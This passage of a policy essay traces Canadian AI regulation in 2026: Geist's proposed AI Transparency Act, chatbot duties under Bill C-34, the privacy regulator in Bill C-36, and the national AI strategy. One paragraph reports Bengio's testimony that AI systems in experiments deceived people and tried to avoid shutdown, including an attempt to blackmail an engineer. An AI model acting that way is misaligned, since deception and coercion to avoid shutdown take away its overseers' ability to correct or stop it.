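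On the day of the OpenAI meeting, Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes of McGill University sent Solomon and Culture Minister Marc Miller a memo arguing that a revised Online Harms Act should cover chatbots. Owen had already proposed this as a member of the task force. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) argued that a regulator would already have known how OpenAI flagged dangerous content and when it called the police. They wanted companies to disclose their safety procedures, assess risks such as violence and self-harm, publish plans to reduce them, and design chatbots suitable for minors, with an independent regulator enforcing these duties. Like Geist, they opposed a law built mainly around police reporting, because it would require large-scale surveillance and act only when harm was already close.

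Geist's objection is therefore much stronger against the ministers' threats than against this plan, because Parliament could make companies disclose and assess their procedures while leaving section 7 intact. But the risk he described would remain, since a company that must reduce the danger of violence has a reason to scan more conversations. *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026) reported Owen's reply that companies already scan conversations without any regulation, and that the public cannot tell who does it or on what terms.

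Laidlaw agreed with Owen that the bill should cover chatbots but wanted the government to set any threshold for police reports very narrowly. Both sat on an expert panel that the federal government had reconvened to advise on the new bill. In rdnewsNOW's *Online harms bill should cover AI chatbots* (2026), Laidlaw said she could not see how the government could bring the legislation back without covering a technology that was "facilitating some of the most harm" to vulnerable people.

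### Geist's AI Transparency Act

Geist presented his alternative to the House of Commons industry committee on 23 March and to the Senate's transport and communications committee on 21 April. In *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities* (Geist, 2026), he told MPs that the pressure to act quickly was understandable but risky. He said that reviving Bill C-27 under a new name would repeat an old mistake and might make Canada less competitive in AI. But he accepted that future rules might sort AI systems by risk. He also wanted the government to explain which existing laws and guidelines already apply to AI.

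Geist's first priority was a new privacy law. By April he was saying that the old reform would not be enough, because AI can identify people by combining harmless pieces of information. In *Addressing the AI Policy Challenge*, Geist (2026) wrote, "AI's real privacy threat isn't what it learns. It's what it figures out." He recommended flexible rules for the personal data that goes into AI models and new checks on their output, including "inference auditing". He did not define the term, which presumably means testing what a system can deduce about people.

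His second priority was an AI Transparency Act, which would require companies to disclose three things:

- their user safety policies, including the standards for going beyond flagging content or banning a user
- the works they include in large language models, so that creators can ask for removal
- government and police demands aimed at users or content, in annual reports

Geist used Tumbler Ridge as his main example of why Canada needed this law. He told both committees that nobody should need a meeting with executives to learn when a company bans users or calls the police. But OpenAI had published its basic standard on 26 August 2025, two months after the ban and more than five months before the attack, so Solomon could have read it without meeting anyone. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), reviewers could ban a user who was planning to harm others, and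 might go to the police if they found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others".

The first part of Geist's law would have made such disclosure compulsory and, if Parliament worded it well, more detailed. OpenAI's August post did not explain how reviewers decided whether a threat was imminent. O'Leary's letter suggests that they looked for a target, means and timing. Outside experts could have challenged this demanding test earlier if they had known about it. But publishing the policy would not have told those experts about this user, her messages or the discussion among OpenAI's staff. A company can also publish a poor standard and follow it, so disclosure alone would not have led anyone to call the police.

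A week after Geist's Senate appearance, OpenAI described its process more fully in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The company said that trained staff review flagged accounts and that a smaller number of cases go to a deeper investigation with "structured criteria". It did not publish the criteria, which supports Geist's preference for a legal duty over voluntary disclosure, although publishing very detailed criteria could help dangerous users avoid detection.

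The second part, on training works, would have revealed nothing about Tumbler Ridge, since it addresses the copyright dispute.

The third part would also have missed the case, because an annual count of police demands would not include OpenAI's own decision not to contact the police. In his op-ed, Geist had asked for a slightly different figure, the total number of times companies disclose information to governments or the police. That figure would be more useful. If companies also had to publish how many users they ban for violence, a large gap between bans and police reports might have led someone to question OpenAI's threshold.

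In his opening statements, Geist did not say who would enforce the law or what the penalties would be. Owen and Hayes had a better answer. Under their plan, a regulator could have examined OpenAI's internal criteria before the attack and pressed the company to change them, though it would still have had to recognize the problem in time.

### Bengio and Geist on the same panel

Geist shared the March hearing with Bengio and Colin Bennett, a privacy scholar at the University of Victoria. Bengio received most of the questions and described much larger dangers than Geist did. The Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026) records him saying that the leading AI companies are in a race that makes them neglect safety. He mentioned deepfakes, cyberattacks and users who become emotionally dependent on chatbots. He also worried about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues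 goals its makers did not intend. He said that AI systems in experiments had deceived people and tried to avoid shutdown, in one case by trying to blackmail an engineer. He cited a poll in which 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent.

Bengio wanted Canada to legislate with like-minded countries. Companies would have to disclose how they manage risks and show that their systems will not cause harms that scientists can anticipate. "That is all," he told the committee, comparing the idea to the rules for bridges and planes. This is a bigger demand than he implied, because he had also told MPs that companies cannot mathematically guarantee how their systems will behave.

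Bengio also disagreed with Geist about Europe. Geist said the European approach had failed to win broad support and could cost Canada investment. Bengio called it a "myth" that regulation explains Europe's weakness in AI, and blamed cautious investors and a lack of self-confidence. He noted that all but one of the American companies had agreed to what the EU's law and code of practice required. Bennett also thought the EU AI Act had its categories about right, and he wanted an overarching Canadian AI law, whether or not it was called AIDA, but he agreed with Geist that a stronger privacy law was urgent.

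Dominique O'Rourke, a Liberal MP, asked how Parliament could take its time over legislation if AI might displace many workers within five years. "I think we need to go faster," Bengio replied, recalling how quickly governments had acted when the pandemic began. Geist had just warned the same MPs that the worst outcome would be wasting the opportunity on "the wrong legislation". His AI Transparency Act would give the public some of the information Bengio wanted, but it would not require a company to show that its system is safe before release, or allow a regulator to stop it.

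## A strategy without an AI act and Geist's verdict, June to December 2026

Solomon released the national AI strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026, five months after his original deadline. Its argument is that Canada will benefit from AI only if people and businesses use it, and that they will use it only if they trust it. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* calls trust the "north star" and cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems.

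Most of the measures promote adoption. The government wants 60 percent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 percent. It promised free AI training, AI agents for all post-secondary students, $200 million for health projects and a supercomputer by 2031. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) put the spending on AI use and literacy at more than $2 billion, though some of the measures were not new.

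The strategy contains no plan for a general AI law. The government promised to modernize privacy law and to introduce an online safety law that would also cover chatbots. It added $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to study risks and evaluate models. The strategy also includes a certification programme for trustworthy AI products and unspecified work on transparency, such as watermarks in AI-generated content.

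In his foreword, Solomon defended the plan as the "pragmatic and prudent approach" Canadians had asked for. That is only partly true, because members of the public also asked for penalties and strict liability laws during the sprint. The reasoning about trust is also incomplete. The government cited a Statistics Canada finding that 78 percent of businesses without AI do not see how it would benefit their goods or services, and a better privacy law will not give those businesses a use for it.

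### Geist's verdict on the strategy

Geist published his assessment, *AI for All, Details to Follow*, the same day. He called the decision to drop an EU-style act "justifiable", because the European model had not spread worldwide and the EU was struggling to implement it. He liked the support for open-source AI, which reduces dependence on a few companies and lowers costs for smaller ones. He also approved of the plans to make health data easier to use in research and AI.

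On copyright, the government had not adopted the heritage committee's proposal to require creators' consent for AI training. It offered a $50 million programme to help creators use AI "on their own terms". Geist preferred this to new licensing rules, though the programme gave nothing to creators who wanted payment for the use of their works.

Geist's main complaint was that the government had put off the hard decisions. "Spending money is the easy part," he wrote. He thought government adoption programmes had a poor record and that using public money to replace private investment was wasteful. In his view, the government could do more by writing laws that encourage investment and trust.

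Geist found the weak section on transparency hardest to understand. He had proposed an AI Transparency Act to both houses of Parliament that spring, and the government had responded with watermarks and a voluntary certificate. Companies would still not have to disclose which works they used to train their models. He also doubted that privacy and online safety laws could deal with every serious risk, citing automated hiring and police use of AI.

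### Canadian servers and American courts

The government also wants "sovereign" computing infrastructure, meaning data centres under Canadian control. In December 2025, Geist had called the focus on infrastructure spending misplaced, and the strategy did not change his mind.

Geist argues that a server's location does not determine who can obtain the data on it. If a hospital stores patient records in a Montreal data centre run by a company that also operates in the United States, a US court can order the company to hand over the records under the American CLOUD Act. Geist wants a privacy law strong enough to serve as a "blocking statute", which would forbid companies to comply with such orders. Without one, he wrote, the new infrastructure would be "sovereignty theatre".

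This is a good argument against relying on a data centre's location. But ownership matters as well as law, since an American court would have much less power over an operator with no business in the United States. A blocking statute would also leave some companies with contradictory orders from two countries, and they might obey whichever order carried the larger penalties. The privacy bill that followed provides for privacy impact assessments when data is sent outside Canada, but leaves the details to regulations.

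A few weeks later Geist described a different danger. In June the US government used export controls to make Anthropic, the maker of Claude, suspend its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, for all customers worldwide. The government lifted the controls after two weeks of negotiations, but only organizations it approved could use the most powerful version. It was also approving customers for OpenAI's newest model one at a time.

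In *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat*, Geist (2026) concluded that Canadians had worried about foreign access to their data but overlooked the risk of losing access to the best AI. He wanted Ottawa to raise the issue in trade negotiations and press Washington to hold Canadian firms to the same security requirements as American ones, or at least to give Canada priority over other allies.

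A blocking statute would not help with this problem, and the case for domestic models looks stronger than Geist's comments on the strategy suggested. He accepted that support for Cohere and open models reduces dependence on the United States, but he did not think Canada could end that dependence by building its own technology. His own solution depends on American goodwill, and by September the trade talks had collapsed.

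### Bill C-34 and the duties of chatbot companies

On 10 June the government tabled Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It revives the platform rules of the Online Harms Act, adds a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, and regulates AI chatbots for the first time. The government thus proposed rules for one kind of AI product within a week of rejecting a general AI law.

Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, set out the main duties. A chatbot company would have to:

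- reduce the risk that its chatbot communicates harmful content
- interrupt the conversation if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff
- reduce the risk that the chatbot poses as a human or a licensed professional, encourages violence or self-harm, or manipulates users into an emotional attachment that isolates them
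- publish its criteria for notifying the police, if it has any, and the number of notifications it makes

The bill does not ban chatbots for children or require companies to report users to the police, though a review after five years would consider adding a reporting duty. Geist, who had opposed mandatory reporting in March, welcomed its omission. The bill improves on the proposal he took to Parliament because the public would also learn how often companies contact the police on their own initiative.

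Geist called the chatbot duties reasonable and close to recent laws in California and New York. This is softer than his earlier objection that such a law would lead companies to analyse private conversations. A company's software would almost certainly still have to analyse what users write in order to interrupt one who describes a planned attack, but it could refer that user to a crisis line automatically, without sending the conversation to the police or even to a human reviewer.

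He objected more strongly to the definition of a chatbot. The bill covers any AI system "capable" of simulating a sustained human-like relationship, including friendship or therapy. Geist pointed out that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would meet this definition, even though most people use them for other things. Cabinet could exempt systems with a single specified purpose, but it has not said which.

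The bill's breadth is easier to defend than Geist suggests. The Tumbler Ridge shooter used ChatGPT, so a law limited to products sold as companions would not have covered the case that prompted the new duties. His criticism of the exemptions is stronger, because a company that builds a tutoring program, for example, cannot tell from the bill whether it will have to comply.

Geist (2026) counted 50 important matters that Bill C-34 leaves to be decided later, 19 by cabinet and 31 by the new regulator. They include how many users a service must have before the law applies, which social media services must exclude children, and how companies should check ages. Maanit Zemel, an internet lawyer in Toronto, cited Geist's count in Canadian Lawyer's *Details are vague about how Bill C-34 will ban kids* and said the bill contained "fragments of a plan to maybe do something in the future".

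A count of 50 gives minor and major decisions equal weight, and every regulatory law leaves some details for later. Bill C-34 also specifies the duties of chatbot companies more fully than AIDA specified those of the makers of high-impact systems. But the open questions include which services the law covers, and leaving coverage open was also AIDA's central fault.

Some lawyers dismissed the bill, but Barry Sookman, who had opposed AIDA, called it an ambitious attempt to combine several international trends. Sookman (2026) found key elements of European Union regulation in it, so Canada had not moved away from the European approach as completely as AIDA's fate might suggest.

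### One regulator for online safety and privacy

Bill C-34 would create a Digital Safety Commission to write rules and guidance, handle complaints, audit companies, issue orders and impose fines. The commission would also decide which social media services are safe enough to be exempt from the age limit. It would have to consider freedom of expression, equality and privacy, and would have no power over private messages. The largest administrative fine would be $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater. The Online Harms Act had allowed 6 percent, and Geist suspected that the government was trying to avoid another trade dispute with Washington.

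Solomon's privacy bill of 15 June, Bill C-36, would also put the commission in charge of private-sector privacy and rename it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. Cabinet would appoint its five members and choose one of them as privacy and consumer data commissioner. The existing Privacy Commissioner would keep responsibility only for the law on the government's own use of personal data.

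The rules in Bill C-36 matter as much to AI companies as the regulator does. The bill would treat whatever a company infers about someone as personal information, which addresses Geist's April warning about what AI "figures out". People could ask for a human to review an automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. According to the law firm WeirFoulds, companies would have to explain such decisions and describe their use of automated systems in their privacy policies. The firm also noted that the bill does not replace AIDA. These rights would cover some of the risks of automated hiring that worried Geist, but a private-sector privacy law does not cover police use of AI.

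In *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, Geist (2026) welcomed the definition, the right to review, the stronger protection of children's data and the power to issue binding orders and fines. He still refused to support the bill, mainly because of the regulator.

In *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator* (2026), Geist explained that the Privacy Commissioner is an agent of Parliament who is confirmed by both houses and reports directly to them. Cabinet would appoint the new commissioner, who would sit on a commission whose chair and majority deal mainly with online content. That commission would investigate a company, set its fine and review that decision, although the member who set the fine could not take part in the review. Geist feared that the loss of independence might endanger the EU's finding that Canadian privacy law is adequate.

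The government answers that one regulator can treat overlapping problems consistently. McCarthy Tétrault, another law firm, listed deepfakes, age checks and children's safety among the areas where officials expect this to help. These problems do overlap, but Geist noted that Britain and Australia handle them with separate privacy and online safety regulators, which coordinate through joint statements and formal agreements. He could find no comparable democracy that had combined the two.

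The two bills also contradict each other. Under Bill C-34, the commission would have to consult the Privacy Commissioner about age-verification technology. Bill C-36, tabled five days later, would repeal that requirement. The commission could start work on age checks before it takes over privacy, so Geist warned that a system that would affect tens of millions of people might get no privacy review.

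He expected the new privacy rights to arrive in 2030 or 2031, allowing a year for Parliament to pass the bill, 18 months to establish the commission, and at least two more years for it to hire experts and take over responsibility for privacy. In BetaKit's *With update to Canada's privacy laws, feds are building a "super-regulator"*, officials also said that establishing the commission would take at most 18 months, and that the old law and the Privacy Commissioner would stay in place in the meantime.

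The final two years are Geist's own estimate, and the rights could come sooner if the commission hires quickly. His alternative is a separate privacy bill that could take effect within about a year under the existing Privacy Commissioner. That timeline is also optimistic, since Bill C-27 spent more than two years in Parliament without a final vote. But his strongest point is that a separate bill would avoid the wait for a new institution.

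### Lawful access against the promise of privacy

On the day Solomon unveiled the strategy, a House of Commons committee was reviewing Bill C-22, the lawful access bill, clause by clause. The bill would require telecommunications and internet companies to keep metadata for up to a year. Metadata includes the time, duration and origin of a call or message and the location of the device, but not the content. The bill would also let the government require companies to build technical means of access for the authorities.

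Geist (2026) argued that a government cannot promise a fundamental right to privacy and order blanket retention of records the same day. The EU's highest court struck down a similar European rule because it covered everyone's communications without distinction. Geist also argued that AI systems can use a year of records about almost the whole population to reconstruct people's identities and movements.

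The messaging service Signal said it would leave Canada rather than weaken its encryption, and the Toronto VPN company Windscribe made a similar threat. NordVPN and DuckDuckGo warned they would withdraw their VPN services. A VPN hides a user's internet traffic from outsiders, and the government's own cybersecurity guidance recommends using one.

The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank, mentioned Geist when it discussed these fears. It considered them valid but argued that Bill C-22 is more transparent than the ways authorities already obtain data, and that Canada should focus on public oversight and privacy reform. Better oversight could limit abuse of the records, but it would not address the European court's objection to collecting so many of them.

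Geist shows convincingly that Bill C-22 conflicts with the promise of privacy. His claim that it drives AI companies away is less well supported, since the companies he named sell private messaging, search and VPN services. It is also uncertain whether the bill would make ordinary people less willing to use AI, because few may connect telecom records with a chatbot.

### "Version 3.0"

At the end of June, Geist (2026) tried to fit these measures into a longer history in *The Two Weeks That Reshaped Canada’s Digital Policy*, dividing a decade of Liberal digital policy into three versions. In the first, the Trudeau government embraced technology companies and hardly regulated them. In the second, it tried to "make web giants pay" for Canadian news, film and television, and added a digital services tax. Meta blocked news links, the streaming law stalled in court, and the online harms and AI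 bills failed.

Geist dated the start of version 3.0 to Carney's decision to drop the digital services tax in mid-2025. On 3 June 2026, a day before it released the strategy, the government also told the broadcast regulator to review its new investment requirements for streaming services. In Geist's view, the government then blamed regulators for its failures and moved power to cabinet and a single new commission, and it promoted these changes as protection for children.

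The first theme fits the evidence well. It explains why ministers would displace the Privacy Commissioner rather than give him the power to impose fines, which he had lacked. But "version 3.0" also has to cover a retreat from taxes and streaming obligations, a large new set of rules for social media, and an AI strategy built on spending. Geist admitted that it was tempting to see no underlying policy, only ministers working at cross-purposes, and the contradiction over age checks suggests that they partly were. Solomon was responsible for privacy, and Culture Minister Marc Miller for social media.

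### The bills and the transparency consultation

None of these bills moved quickly. The digital rights group OpenMedia expected a House committee to begin studying Bill C-36 in the fall and asked supporters to defend the Privacy Commissioner. Debate on Bill C-34 continued in the autumn, and Geist titled one post on it *Regulator First, Rules Later*. The government cut off committee debate on Bill C-22 in June, but in November the bill was before a Senate committee, where Geist testified.

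In late July the government opened a consultation on AI transparency, a subject Geist had found missing from the strategy. It ran until late September. Solomon advertised it with an AI-generated video of Toronto's CN Tower taking off like a rocket, as The Canadian Press' *Human or AI bot?* (2026) reported. He wanted to know how people should be able to recognize AI content and tell when they are dealing with a machine.

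Since early August, the EU has required AI systems to tell users that they are not human and has required labels on deepfakes, according to Global News' *Europe’s new AI transparency rules are in effect. Should Canada copy them?* (2026).

Geist used the consultation to present his AI Transparency Act again. In *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, Geist (2026) asked for the same three kinds of disclosure as in the spring and argued that the bills before Parliament would not be enough. Bill C-36 was unlikely to make automated decisions more transparent before 2030, and the labels in Bill C-34 would not fully solve the problem of misleading AI content. Bill C-34 requires social media services to do the labelling, so a deepfake that spreads elsewhere could go unlabelled.

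The Canadian Bar Association was more cautious about labels. In CBA National's *Advancing AI transparency* (2026), it recommended rules proportionate to risk instead of a notice on every use of AI. Geist's proposal is compatible with that, because it deals mostly with what companies tell the public about their own conduct, such as when they would call the police, which a label on an AI-written message would not show.

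### Solomon turns to AI safety

By autumn Solomon was talking much more about the dangers of AI, and mostly about international action. In June, Altman had proposed a forum where countries could agree on AI standards. According to an OpenAI executive cited by The Logic, Carney, a former central banker, compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which countries set up after the 2008 crisis to help prevent another. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind reportedly wanted the United States to lead any such effort.

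On 22 September Solomon discussed an international AI safety organization with his G7 counterparts (Karadeglija, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). In November he expressed concern about the "frontier of AI", meaning the most advanced systems, and told Jäger, "Our number one priority is Canadian safety" (*Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*, 2026). A week later Carney called the lack of global AI governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026).

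By then, both men were promoting a "global technology stability board". Solomon said at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa on 3 December that countries needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

Geist concentrated on the domestic bills that autumn. As of 19 November, he had not tagged a blog post with Solomon's name since the end of June. But his complaint about deferred choices also applies to the Financial Stability Board, which cannot impose its standards. Its members have to put them into effect through their own laws and regulators. Canada has regulators for its banks. For frontier AI it has a safety institute that can evaluate models, but neither the strategy nor the June bills would let the institute stop a company from releasing one.
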